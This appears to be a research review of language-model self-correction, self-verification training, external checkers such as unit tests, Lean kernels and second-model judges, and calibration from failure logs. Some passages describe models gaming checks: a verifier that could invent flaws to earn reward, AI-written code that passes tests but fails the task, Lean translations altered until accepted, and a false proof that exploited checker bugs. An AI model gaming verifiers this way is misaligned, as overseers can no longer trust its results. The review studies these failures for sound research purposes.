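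This fix takes unusually little effort, but tests with planted errors make it look more effective than it is. Tsui also took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, though they may have lacked the knowledge to fix many of the others. The main test sets also contain only faulty answers, so the results for "Wait" don't show how often the word would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

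Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, varied the supposed source more widely. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim in a user's message, a calculator's output or a block of stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these versions significantly increased how often the model openly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false sums when they appeared only in its reasoning, but rejected 87% of them when they were repeated in stored memory.

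Models will challenge a false claim in stored memory, which is encouraging for a failure record. But the experiment gave the models a large hint by repeating one claim from a long trace, and a real system would have to find that claim first. Some of the effect came from setting the claim apart with brackets or tags, without changing its source. The experiment also counted only explicit rejections. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so more rejections did not mean more right answers. gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, already rejected 77% of its own false claims and showed no clear gain.

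Reasoning models seem to have less of a blind spot, as Tsui's account of the training data would predict. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, which follows a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive correction, which starts from doubt alone. Ordinary models almost never corrected themselves proactively. In the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, 24% of successful corrections were proactive. This figure covers only traces that recovered and ended in the right answer, so it leaves out doubts that didn't lead to a successful correction. The other 76% followed a visible contradiction or failed check, which a fluent but mistaken derivation may never produce.

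### When the model knows it has failed

Reflection may fail even when a model is told which of its attempts were wrong. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply new trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published test item. Three of the eight models also graded the questions. The model that had supplied them then learned which had failed, explained why, wrote itself advice and tried again.

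The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but 85.4% of the second attempts that failed broke the same kind of rule as the first. Much of this repetition would happen by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common. If the second failures had been drawn at random from the same mix, 74.7% would have matched. The observed rate is about 11 points higher, so the tendency to repeat an error is real but much weaker than the 85.4% figure makes it look.

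A plain retry, in which the model replaced the failed items without any advice, worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection. Only written explanations did somewhat better, so most of the improvement probably came from trying again. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, stated that it wasn't in the published tests, learned that the item had failed, and then chose the same riddle for the same reason. It could state the rule but didn't check the riddle against the list of items the rule excluded. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others.

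The automatic marking agreed only moderately with human markers, and stronger models have replaced all eight models. Still, the result shows why a record containing only "this failed" may not prevent the next failure.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether a model's confidence can indicate which of its errors it can fix. They gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. For each question, the model gave an answer and stated its confidence. They then showed the model its answer and had it judge whether the answer was right and answer again. The model always output the most likely token, so random sampling could not improve the second answer.

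Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, unlike in the 2023 experiments, because the model rejected few answers and was usually right when it did. It approved 98% of its right answers, so it changed very few of them to wrong ones, and more than 80% of the answers it rejected were wrong. But it also approved 68% of its wrong answers.

Stated confidence helped predict which wrong answers the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.74, while token probabilities did no better than chance (0.48). The model changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were correct. Stated confidence was little better than chance at predicting which ones (0.52). A probe trained on the hidden state just after the first answer reached 0.61, and a similar probe on a smaller Qwen model reached 0.77. The model's hidden state therefore contains some information about which errors it can fix that its stated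 confidence does not convey.

The rule for choosing between retrying and abstaining depends on the chance that the next answer will be right, which low stated confidence in the first answer doesn't measure.

### Training a model to check itself

Most of these models had not been trained specifically to judge their own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses which found that most of the checking in reasoning traces had little effect on the final answer. They tried rewarding models for how they judged their own answers.

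1. The model writes eight solutions to each maths problem, and a program marks them against the known answers.
2. The researchers drop malformed solutions and problems that the model never solved. They then choose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from a variety of problems, so that the model cannot do well by always giving the same verdict.
3. The model sees a problem and one of its own solutions, and judges whether the solution is right.
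4. Reinforcement learning rewards correct verdicts. The updated model writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training, which rewards correct solutions, and with a version that alternates between the two. They measured judgement by having the models assess another model's solutions, and problem-solving by average accuracy over six maths tests.

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Solving: alternating |
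|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Models trained only to judge solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The largest one also wrote about a quarter as much text per problem. In a separate test on 1,545 partial solutions with planted mistakes, a model trained to judge recovered more often than one trained to solve.

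Training to judge improved judging more than training to solve did, but the advantage shrank with model size, from 16 points in the smallest model to less than one in the largest. All three models are very small by current standards, so it is unclear whether a frontier model would gain anything. Even the best of them misjudged three solutions in ten.

Pursuing both goals in every training step left the largest model at 37.2%, and alternating between them worked better. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) similarly teaches a model to prefer correct steps first, and only then to flag and fix bad ones. If a model learns both at once while its steps are still poor, its mistakes in judging and repairing them can compound.

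A program can check a numerical answer, but most proofs written in ordinary language have no such answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) built a training loop for proofs after noticing that a model asked to write and assess a proof tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

1. Mathematicians mark proofs 1 for sound, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. A verifier learns to list a proof's flaws and predict its mark, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between its mark and the mathematicians'.
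2. A verifier could earn this reward by predicting the right mark while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore mark some of its analyses too, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learns to judge whether the flaws exist and justify the mark. Its score then multiplies the verifier's reward.
3. A generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. The verifier marks the proof, and the meta-verifier scores the assessment.
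4. As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to check. The system collects many analyses of each new proof, uses the meta-verifier to discard invented flaws, and assigns a mark. These proofs then train a better verifier.

For output in the required format, the generator's reward is

R = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own mark) × (score for its assessment)

If the generator gives full marks to a worthless proof, the reward is 0. If it rates the proof as worthless and explains the failure well, the reward is 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. Accurately assessing a bad proof therefore raises the reward, but much less than finding a good one does.

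The generator's reward for grading its own work depends on plain distance, which is not a proper scoring rule. The loop therefore trains the generator to give verdicts but not calibrated probabilities.

Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the marks less accurate. But the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the verifier had been trained to earn high scores from it.

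The competition results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded them. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. The same model wrote and checked the proofs. For each problem, it first wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed every check, and on the others it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

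A model can learn to find errors by rereading, at least in mathematics and with a great deal of computation, though the training initially depended on expert marks. Passing 64 checks doesn't guarantee correctness the way passing a sound verifier does, because all 64 checks come from the same model and may miss the same error.

### Frontier models as proofreaders

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how well recent models find natural errors in difficult work. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 107 contained an error. Eight models then checked the solutions without seeing the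 correct answers.

Claude Fable 5, the best checker, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and only 4% of the sound ones, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. By Bayes' rule, its approval raised the chance that a solution was sound from 55% to 81%, which is useful but means that about one approved solution in five still contained an error. Several weaker checkers did little better than chance.

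Locating the errors was much harder. On average, the eight checkers named the exact faulty step in only 26% of the faulty solutions. Part of the difficulty comes from the task itself, since even when the physicists and the AI annotators both saw an error, they chose the same step only about half the time. On the 19 solutions where everyone agreed about the step, the checkers' average rose to 38%.

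Most of this proofreading was of other models' work. Gemini 3.1 Pro also checked its own solutions, and the share of errors it caught was 8 percentage points lower than in other models' solutions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then showed seven of the checkers some solutions with wrong final answers and told them that the answers were known to be correct. Fable 5 had flagged 83% of these solutions before being told this, but now flagged only 19%. Even when a checker had earlier named the exact faulty step, it now passed the solution in 55% of cases. A model that rereads its own confident error may be in a similar position, because it already favours the conclusion it is checking.

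## What do tests from outside the model add?

An arithmetic program or a proof checker, unlike a model rereading its own work, applies the same rules whatever answer the model gave, so its result can add information that rereading cannot. How much it adds depends on how often the test passes wrong answers and rejects right ones.

### Self-critique against a sound verifier

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it plans a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised. A simple program can check any answer to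 these problems, and many researchers assumed that checking would also be easier than solving for language models.

In one set-up, GPT-4 judged its own answer and tried again with its criticism added to the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In the others, a sound verifier checked the answers. In some of these, GPT-4 was told either only whether its answer was correct or what the first error was, such as that an expression came to 12. In the simplest, GPT-4 received no feedback, and the program repeated the original question until an answer passed.

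| Problem | One answer | Self-critique | Verifier, verdict only | Verifier, first error explained | Verifier, question repeated up to 15 times | Most common of 15 answers, no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

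Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, mostly because GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers. In a separate count of its verdicts on 500 colourings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. It approved 30 colourings, of which five were correct, so the colourings it approved were correct less often (17%) than the full set (24%).

The last two columns both use up to 15 answers to the same question. Choosing the most common answer was hardly better than asking once, while using the verifier raised the score on the Game of 24 from 5% to 28%. GPT-4 was producing correct answers that it could not identify as correct and that majority voting did not select.

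Stechly and colleagues conclude that the verdict matters far more than the explanation, and the table supports this for three of the problems. In Blocksworld, though, explaining the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while repeating the question 25 times reached only 72%. A good explanation can evidently help when the model is able to use it. Listing every error instead of just the first gave no further gain.

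The experiment used GPT-4, which is long out of date, but it also shows why soundness matters so much when a system retries. Suppose a test passes 20% of wrong answers and the model faces a problem it cannot solve. After 15 wrong answers, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. A sound verifier never passes a wrong answer, so the system eventually gives up.

### What one result is worth

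Most tests are not sound, so a pass only changes the probability that an answer is right. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and a test passes 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, then 665 right answers and 60 wrong ones pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to about 92%.

| Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before testing | 700 | 300 | 70% |
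| Passed the test | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| Failed the test | 35 | 240 | 13% |
| Passed a second, independent test too | 632 | 12 | 98% |
| Passed a second test with the same blind spots | 665 | 60 | 92% |

Bayes' rule is easier to apply repeatedly in odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. A pass multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers passed / share of wrong answers passed)

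The odds start at 7 to 3. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, giving about 11 to 1. A second independent pass multiplies them by 4.75 again, giving about 53 to 1. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.80, or one sixteenth, so a failure on this test is stronger evidence than a pass.

Two tests are independent here if a wrong answer that passed the first is no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the second. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out what happens when tests are not independent. Some wrong answers are more likely than others to pass a check, and those that pass the first are disproportionately the ones likely to pass again. Later checks therefore remove fewer and fewer errors.

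In Han's main example, half the answers are right, right answers always pass, and the average wrong answer passes a check 30% of the time. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the surviving answers would be right. If verdicts on the same wrong answer had a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% would be right. After ten checks, about one surviving answer in 170,000 would be wrong if the checks were independent, compared with about one in 55 with that correlation. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data.

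Extra checks can even lower the share of right answers among those that pass. Suppose 15 of the wrong answers in the set of 1,000 pass every time, while the others pass just often enough to keep the average pass rate for wrong answers at 20%. Each right answer still has a 5% chance of failing each check. The share of right answers among those that pass every check then peaks at about 97.4% after four checks and falls to 94.4% after twenty, because the later checks remove almost no wrong answers but still reject right ones.

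### What different tests can miss

| Test | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | The program runs and gives this output for this input | The output, or the program's behaviour on other inputs |
| Unit tests | The code gives the expected results in the cases someone wrote down | Every other case and requirement |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | The match between the formal statement and the intended one |
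| Recomputing by another route | Two methods agree | An assumption that both methods share |
| Looking up a source | The source exists and contains the quoted words | The source itself, or whether it supports the claim |
| Second language model | Another model found no fault | An error that both models favour |

The problem of drawing two aces without replacement shows how recomputing works. Multiplying 4/52 by 3/51 gives a probability of 1/221. Counting pairs of cards gives the same answer, because six of the 1,326 possible pairs are pairs of aces. This second calculation would expose the mistaken answer of 1/169. But if the model had misread the question and assumed that the first card goes back into the pack, both methods would give 1/169.

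*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI-assisted research in economic theory, reports an example of a weak check. One model tried to refute claims that another had proposed, and computer simulations tested some of them. Each simulation ran from only one random starting point, and at least one produced an odd result that the write-up barely discussed. The paper treats surviving attempts at refutation as evidence short of proof, because a flawed intermediate result would also survive if both models accepted it.

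An ordinary program can check whether a source the model cites exists and whether it contains the quoted sentence. Deciding whether that sentence supports the model's claim is harder because it requires interpretation, so a person or another language model usually does it.

### Code that passes its tests and fails the task

Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are quick and give a clear pass or fail, so they are the usual way to grade coding agents. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how well passing these tests predicts whether people would use the code.

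METR studied AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. METR therefore scored the models relative to the human patches, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

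Even on this adjusted scale, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models scored about 24 points lower on average when maintainers judged the patches than when automated tests did. Some patches were rejected for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the problem, and better tests might have caught those errors.

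Unlike human contributors, the models had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The result is therefore weak evidence about what current models can do, but it does show that a test's error rate depends on what counts as right. The tests make almost no mistakes if "right" means giving the expected results in the listed cases, but they pass a large share of wrong answers if it means code that a maintainer would accept.

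Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out in a 2026 review of coding benchmarks that developers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch for only one of the 27 issues the maintainers rechecked.

### What a proof checker settles

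Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Its central program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and axioms. This makes Lean the closest thing to a sound verifier for advanced reasoning.

Such a check can settle even a proof as long as that of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof across roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of 43.1 million lines. They found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton,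 Ilin and colleagues, replaces a faulty argument.

Readers can accept this result without trusting the agents, because the kernel would have rejected each faulty step even if an agent had been confidently wrong thousands of times. A measure of the agents' confidence could not provide this assurance.

But the kernel cannot determine whether the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such results, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might write it in Lean for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because a, b and c can all be zero.

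The meaning of the classification's final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the post appeared in November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. The author considers the completed proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a mistake had left a group off the list, the statement would have been false and the kernel would not have accepted a proof. However, a mistake that let too many groups onto the list would have weakened the theorem without blocking the proof, so it is still worth checking the definitions, which is far less work than checking 43.1 million lines.

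Sometimes it is easy to see that the Lean code doesn't match the paper's theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture in commutative algebra, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily be misled. The check is valuable when the code and theorem match. Three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error.

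A correct theorem can also come with a wrong explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean check therefore supports the formal theorem but not the written reasoning. Similarly, a test that confirms only the final answer does not support the reasoning trace behind it.

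Finally, the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug within an hour of the report.

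Paulson, in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble and knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura disagrees, because fooling both programs took two different bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Lean has since gained four additional kernels, including one with a computer-checked proof of its consistency (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). The episode is still a warning about the earlier arithmetic, because even if two checkers have unrelated faults, a capable model that searches for anything both will accept can find where those faults overlap.

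### Asking a second model

A second language model can review almost any answer, including those that no program can test. Its value depends on how different it is from the first. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models on nine kinds of task. They measured a checker's gain as the share of right answers among those it approves, minus the share among all answers. The test in the 1,000-answer example has a gain of 22 percentage points.

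Models gained least from checking their own work, more from a checker in the same family and most from one in a different family. Checking helped less when the two models' solutions were more alike. Stronger solvers were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family. Self-checking may have added so little partly because reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors to catch afterward. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

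Models from different companies still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Some of this agreement is natural because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after accounting for shared developers and designs. A user who switches to a better second model may therefore get a checker that is more skilled but less independent.

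Adding more models does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even a panel of a thousand would be worth less than 2.6.

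The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. All nine members agreed on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. Unanimity among models is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. These figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the "right" verdict was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the pairs. A separate task, choosing the better of two responses, gave a similar result of 2.0 votes.

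Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a faster kind of model built for making judgements. The language models also made nearly all of the faster model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length.

Model checkers also differ in which mistakes they make. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If a solver is right 70% of the time, this checker's approval raises the probability that an answer is right to 85%. A second checker in the review, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. For the same solver, its approval would raise the probability to almost 99%, but its rejection would lower it only to 48%, so a rejected answer is worth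 rechecking before it is discarded. The wrong answers in the second test were artificially corrupted, and real errors are probably harder to catch.

### Where no quick test exists

The strongest tests cover a fairly small part of what people ask models to do. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic, where an answer must satisfy explicit rules. It helped less with factual questions, because a checker that lacks a fact cannot supply it by reasoning.

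Even in mathematics, setting up the test can be a large project. Xena reports that a Lean version of the statement alone of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. Running the test can also require a powerful computer. The author's computer ran out of memory checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

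For other questions, a test exists but its result comes too late. A forecast can be checked only after the event, and a business plan may take years to fail. Some tasks, such as judging an essay or choosing the better of two job applicants, have no agreed standard, and even experts disagree about the same case.

Many everyday requests have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. If a model summarises a patient's medical record, a program can confirm that every drug and dose in the summary appears in the record. But somebody qualified has to read the record to determine whether the summary leaves out a finding that would have changed the treatment.

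## Does a model judge itself better after reading its record of failures?

When no quick test exists, a system has to rely more on its record of past failures. The simplest way to use the record is to put it in the prompt, so the model reads it before starting a new task. This needs no training and works with any chatbot.

Reading the record might reduce a model's overconfidence across all tasks, or it might show the model which tasks it is likely to get wrong. It might also lead the model to give more wrong answers, because models tend to continue the patterns in their context (everything they read before producing the next token), and a list of failures is a pattern of wrong answers.

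### Nine coding contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) first measured how well models predict their success without a record of failures. The models read 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. Every model expected to solve more tasks than it did, even though the prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. Most models still did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they solved than to those they failed, which the study measured with AUROC. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were not clearly less overconfident or better at ranking the tasks. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell as ability rose and AUROC tended to improve, though most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several models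 from other families.

In the central experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, so that it could learn from experience. Each time, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, learned whether the code passed, and gained $1 for a success or lost $1 for a failure. Everything stayed in the context, including the failed code. The researchers also instructed the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

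The researchers made half the contracts solvable by drawing on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. A sequence of nine contracts can arrange solvable and unsolvable tasks in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and each model worked through all of them. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its success perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

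Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many contracts at first, but it cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate or its confidence, and its profits stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, and each model's average stated chance of success was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

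The profits came mostly from being cautious. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, GPT-4.1's improved only slightly, and those of several smaller models got worse. A model can earn more without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose, for example, that it receives 100 offers and states only two levels of confidence.

| Stated chance of success | Contracts | Solvable | Profit if the model accepts them all |
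|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 40 | $20 |
| 70% | 40 | 10 | −$20 |

With equal stakes, the threshold for accepting a contract is 50%. The model's stated confidences, 90% and 70%, are both above that, so it accepts everything and earns nothing. Subtracting 25 points from each leaves 65% and 45%. The model now declines the doubtful group and earns $20, but its AUROC stays at 0.70. A uniform correction was enough because the model's confidence was already lower for the doubtful group, though the model wasn't using that difference. If it had stated the same confidence for every contract, as Models A and B did, it would have earned nothing by lowering that confidence.

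The choice of tasks also made the problem easier. All the models had solved the same 271 tasks and failed the same 193, so a model could do well by recognising hard tasks, without knowing anything about its own abilities. The 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed would have tested self-knowledge better, but the researchers left them out.

The experiment also made learning harder in one respect. A model learned the outcomes only of contracts it accepted, so one that became too cautious would get little evidence of its mistake. Any failure record has the same gap if the system abstains and nobody works out what the answer would have been.

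The models' decisions did follow their stated confidence. At each level of earnings, Barkan and colleagues found a confidence cut-off above which the models accepted nearly every contract and below which they declined nearly every one. They interpret cut-offs above 50% as risk aversion. By their formula, a model that accepts only above 80% values each extra dollar at 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of the one before, which would be extreme risk aversion for stakes of a dollar. The researchers acknowledge that the models may instead be stating a higher percentage than the estimate that guides their decisions.

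Both experiments ran with written reasoning switched off, because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its trace before predicting whether it would succeed.

### More work, more confidence

The third experiment allowed reasoning and used much longer tasks. Ten models, counting different reasoning settings separately, worked on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue. Its record of its own work grew with each call, but nobody marked any of that work right or wrong.

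All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, which raised their AUROC at first. Their confidence then rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and AUROC fell below its starting value. AUROC recovered for several of them when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished submission. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at telling success from failure as they worked.

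The reasoning models were no better than the others, and some were worse. One possible reason is that a patch looks more complete after forty steps, whether or not it works. A record that shows a model's work but not whether it succeeded may therefore make the model more confident without good reason.

### A log of fifty scored guesses

Nine contracts give a model at most eight outcomes to learn from. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, a study they revised in 2026, used a longer record with a mark for every answer. The model first plays a 50-round game of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In each round, it picks one of four answers and states a confidence c. Its score is

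score if right = 30 × log₂(4c)

score if wrong = 30 × log₂(4(1 − c) / 3)

An answer given with 25% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the reward only to 60 but the loss to 187. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% earns about 19 points on average, reporting 90% earns about 13, and reporting 99% loses about 14. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model earns the most on average by reporting its true chance of being right.

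The system then places a log of the game before each new question. For every round, the log lists the model's answer, its confidence, the right answer and the score. It also includes running averages and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." The prompt in the researchers' recommended version also includes an instruction to think step by step.

They tested four models on academic questions, trivia and school maths problems, and ran each combination five times. The table averages the results.

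| What the researchers added to the question | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| The log | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The full method cut ECE by 58%, but reasoning alone produced four-fifths of that reduction, largely by making more answers right. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved only 12.8% of the maths problems when it answered at once and 85.1% when it reasoned first. It reported being almost certain both times, so its ECE fell from 0.833 to 0.133 mainly because its accuracy rose.

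Adding the log to reasoning lowered ECE further in all 12 combinations of model and question set. This is a benefit, especially where a threshold is used to decide whether the model should answer. But AUROC fell in eight of the 12. Average AUROC fell most for the two reasoning models, o3-mini (from 0.712 to 0.684) and gpt-oss-20B (from 0.736 to 0.701). Because results varied between runs, this is weak evidence that the log harms discrimination, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

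This is partly because the log lists letters, percentages and scores, but not the questions. A model can learn from it how often it was wrong but not what kinds of questions it gets wrong, so the log could help turn Model A into Model B but is poorly suited to producing a Model C. When models answered without reasoning, the log did raise AUROC for the two that began near chance. Gemma-3-27B's rose from 0.558 to 0.651. Perhaps these models had been giving nearly the same high confidence to every answer, and the log led them to use more of the scale.

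Two further tests suggest that the models mostly learned a simple adjustment. Fang and colleagues varied the length of the game for two of the models and found that ten rounds worked about as well as fifty in most cases. With 100 rounds, Llama's ECE on academic questions rose from 0.329 to 0.382. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's human volunteers similarly got almost all of their improvement from the first session of feedback.

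The researchers also tried a second scoring rule, which adds c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They call it strictly proper, but it rewards exaggeration, as a penalty equal to plain distance does. Yet logs scored by this rule worked almost as well, with an average ECE only 0.011 higher, so the models were evidently not responding to the incentive in the scores. The list of errors may have been enough, or even just the statement that they were overconfident.

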